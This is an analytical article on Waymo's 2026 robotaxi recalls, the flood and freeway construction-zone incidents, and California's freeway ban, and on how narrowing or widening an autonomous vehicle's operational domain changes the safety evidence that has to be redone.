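On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and on 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, because every car with the same driving system could make the same mistake.

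The car detected the water but did not stop for it, so a test that counted missed floods would have scored the encounter as a success. Waymo describes the defect as a failure to stop on higher-speed roads after detecting a "potentially" impassable lane, and gives no cause. The perception function met its requirement R if R was "report standing water". If R was "determine whether the car can get through", the word "potentially" in the filing suggests that the system was unsure, and the planning software had to decide how to respond.

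As an interim remedy before it changed the software, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation", its term for something close to an ODD. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The filing defines the recalled product as the driving system before the operational changes of 20 April, so a narrower scope was enough to take a car out of the defective group.

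Flooded lanes are hard to exclude directly, because only the car's own perception can detect most of them. Weather and location are known in advance, but they are only proxies for flooding. A burst water main can flood a road on a sunny day, and most roads stay passable on most rainy days. The filing gives no rainfall limit or list of excluded roads, so outsiders cannot work out how much service Waymo gave up or how many flooded lanes its cars could still reach.

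NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), appears to be the latest public update on the final remedy. It describes the remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to explain it in an amended report.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo's freeway driving has gone through the same cycle more than once. The table draws on Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for events up to June and on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) for those in autumn.

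| Dates in 2026 | Events | Change to freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp closure signs in Phoenix and enter planned construction zones | Waymo restricts it until it has improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricts it again the next day |
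| 16 to 29 June | All driverless cars receive new software | Waymo starts to resume it on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | California bans it from 11 November, and Waymo then pauses it nationwide |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and in this case perception was part of the problem. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, and Waymo says that in the May events cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

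The restriction again came before the repair. NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists the limit on freeway driving as the interim measure while the remedy was under development. The filing does not describe the tests Waymo relied on when it lifted that limit.

The counts before and after the repair are similar, with 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The software may still have made a difference, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and the fleet may have driven many more freeway miles in autumn. The 13 spring incidents also fell on only three days, so they are far from independent.

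*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the state's restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect. The DMV cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. It found that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

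Waymo then filed another recall over its cars' handling of closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that the eleven incidents caused no collisions or injuries. So far, Waymo's remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. On the same day, Waymo also recalled the fleet for failing to stay stopped in response to police hand signals, a problem it had already fixed in software.

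Closing the freeways also changes the conditions inside the remaining domain. If a trip to the airport now follows city streets, the car passes more pedestrians and junctions. Suppose the detector makes a hazardous error in 0.1% of pedestrian encounters, and encounters per trip rise from 20 to 30. Errors per 1,000 trips then rise from 20 to 30, although the detector is as good as before. An operator that narrows the domain to remove one hazard has to check where the traffic goes instead.

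Authorities as well as operators can change the domain. California can change a permit, and Sierra Daily News reports that a local emergency official there can now declare a temporary "do not enter" zone. Driverless cars must stay out of the zone, or leave if they are already inside. A fire can therefore change the domain in minutes, so the cars need a way to receive the new limits and a route out that the perception function can handle.

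### The San Francisco storm of 18 November

A week after the freeway ban took effect, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents. Cars still got stuck, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 am.

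*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped at about 10:20 in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere reported that they had spent an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times, and that they could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

The Oak Street car made the opposite mistake to the one in April by stopping where that made the traffic worse. The April restriction concerned higher-speed roads, while these cars were on city streets. It is unclear from the reports whether Waymo had changed the cars' response to water since April, so the storm is not a test of the flood remedy.

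Reducing the fleet does not narrow the domain. With half as many cars on the road, Waymo could expect about half as many encounters with floodwater, but each remaining car was still as likely to encounter it. To prevent the encounters, Waymo would have had to exclude the streets or hours in which flooding was likely.

The storm also shows why an operator cannot treat exits from the domain as independent. A fallback that works when one car leaves its ODD can fail when weather forces the whole fleet out of its ODD at once. If 500 cars each need five minutes of remote help once every ten hours, about four staff are busy at any time. If every car instead pulls over ten times in an hour and a half and needs the same help each time, the company needs about 280 staff.

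Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that Waymo paused all service in San Francisco before the next storm's rain arrived, starting at 4 am on 23 November with no end date. This made the perception claim much safer, because no car in service could misjudge a flood, but it also took the cars off every dry street in the city.

### Widening the domain to snow

Widening a domain can begin with a regulator's permission. On 21 November 2025 the California DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo announced no timetable for using the new area. The permit sets an outer limit, within which the company still has to decide which streets and conditions the evidence supports.

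A month earlier, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) had set out how the company was preparing for snow:

1. **Data.** Waymo collected tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It divides winter roads into types, such as icy, slushy, well ploughed or lightly dusted.
2. **Design.** The models distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface. When a car detects less grip, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking, and it can share what it learns about the weather with other cars in the city.
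3. **Validation.** Waymo combines driving in snowy cities such as Detroit and Denver with closed-course tests, for example of losing grip on ice. It uses simulation for rare events, such as snow in New Orleans.
4. **Staged release.** The company opens service after validation, under guidelines about when cars may operate in local conditions.

The order is sensible, and the division into types of winter road resembles the cells of an ODD. But Waymo gives no results, such as error rates or miles for each type of road, and no pass mark or limits for snowfall, snow depth or grip. It also doesn't say whether failures in simulated snow matched those in real snow, or what would make it withdraw from a snowy city. The account omits the guidelines for operating in local conditions, which would be the nearest thing to a written winter ODD.

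The mileage alone supports only a weak claim. If "tens of thousands" means 50,000 miles, and the cars made no serious errors, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in about 17,000 miles. That figure would be an average over all the snow the cars drove in. If only 2,000 of those miles were on ice, the corresponding figure for ice would be once in about 670 miles. Waymo's 100 million autonomous miles add little evidence unless they include similar conditions.

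In draft rules, the California DMV (2025) proposed to consider testing from a comparable ODD elsewhere if the manufacturer summarised its crashes, disengagements and braking events there. The rules would still have required 100,000 test miles inside the intended domain in California. Comparability is hard to judge because two cities can have the same rainfall and speed limits but different road signs, drainage and cyclists.

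### Evidence that survives a change

A change to the domain does not invalidate all the earlier evidence. The operator can decide what to repeat by checking which part of the claim each result depends on.

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | Results for the remaining cells | How often each remaining condition occurs; tests that cars stay out of the excluded ones |
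| Wider ODD | Results for the old cells, if the model is the same | Data, tests and estimates of unknown conditions for the new cells |
| New city or map | Results for conditions that look alike in both places | Frequencies, the comparison between the ODD and the place, and every monitor that relies on the map |
| New camera or camera position | Lists of hard scenarios; facts about place and weather | Test results, checks on the simulator, and thresholds for unfamiliar images |
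| Retrained model | Recordings, labels and frequencies | All test results; monitors that read the network's internal values; checks on the simulator |

The last row is demanding because retraining a network to handle snow means repeating the tests in dry weather too. Suppose the old model missed 100 of the 10,000 people in a test and the new one misses 85. The new model found 40 of the people the old one missed, but missed 25 whom the old one had found. If most of those 25 are cyclists at night, the new model is better on average but worse in a cell that the company had already approved.

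Reusing old recordings saves a great deal of driving, but they become less reliable as test data with repeated use. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 3,000 images and keeps the best. If every version really misses 1% of pedestrians and their errors are unrelated, the best version will appear to miss about 0.66%, purely by luck. The company needs fresh images to estimate that version's actual miss rate.

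A new camera causes a different problem, because old recordings contain images from the old camera. Engineers can use them to identify a junction with difficult glare, but someone has to drive there again to test how the new camera performs.

Evidence of failure carries over from one generation of a driving system to another more easily than evidence of success. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, because only those cars could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall, as Rivers reports, covers the fifth and sixth generations. If cars of one generation enter closed lanes, that is a good reason to test the other generation there, but a good record for one would not show that the other is safe.

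Even a new speed limit on the map can move a car into or out of its ODD. If the operator records which test results depend on which versions, an update can automatically produce a list of tests to repeat.

Reports from service provide evidence that no test before release could, but calculating an error rate also requires knowing how often the cars faced the same situation. Eleven incursions would be an error rate of 1.1% if the cars had passed 1,000 freeway closures, and about 0.001% if they had passed a million. Waymo's recall filings of May and July list the events but give no such totals. After a recall, NHTSA requires eight quarterly status reports and three annual ones. Sierra Daily News reports that California's new rules also require broader data reporting. For judging the perception claim, the most useful additions would be how often cars met each condition and how often remote staff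 or test drivers had to correct them.

Narrowing a domain also takes much less evidence than widening it again. Suppose an operator predicts in its safety case that its fleet will enter a closed lane once in 100 days. If the events are independent, the chance of three or more within ten days is about one in 6,500, so three would justify rejecting the prediction. To support the prediction with 95% confidence, the same fleet would have to drive for about 300 days without entering a closed lane. An operator that reopens freeways after a few weeks therefore has to justify most of its confidence with simulation, closed-course tests and driving with a specialist on board.

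### Two readings of frequent narrowing

By June 2026 Waymo had issued four safety recalls in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026). The two in November bring the total to at least six.

The recalls can be read as evidence that the safety process works. Waymo restricted its operations within hours of one empty car encountering a flood, without waiting for a crash. A large fleet also encounters rare conditions sooner than a small one, so the number of recalls can rise even if the cars are getting safer. Rivers cites Waymo's own figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

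The other reading is that Waymo declared too wide a domain to begin with. *Draft Resolution TL-19144*, from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, summarised an earlier version of the domain. The cars could drive at any hour on roads with limits up to 65 mph, in bad weather "including rain and fog". The summary gives no limit on how heavy the rain or how thick the fog could be. Heavy rain floods roads, and road crews routinely close freeway lanes, so a developer could have foreseen both problems without driving millions of miles.

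The crash record cannot settle this, because it averages over all driving. It is more revealing to check whether a condition causes trouble again after the operator readmits it. For floods, the operator quickly imposed one restriction in April, and the failure in November was a different one. This is consistent with a process that works but started from too generous a limit. For freeways, Waymo lifted its restrictions twice, and both times cars entered closed lanes again. Each time it reopened freeways, Waymo was claiming again that the cars could handle construction zones, and the later incidents are evidence against that claim whether or not the original domain was reasonable.

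Waymo might reply that some faults appear only at scale. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides there in November 2025, as Paoletto reports. Records from those years would help show whether Waymo opened the freeways too early. It did if test cars often tried to enter closed lanes and specialists had to take over. If the cars rarely tried to, either the testing included too few closures or later software made the cars worse.

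Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it returns to California's freeways. News reports of the order don't mention a pass mark, such as a number of independent closures that the cars must handle without entering the closed area.
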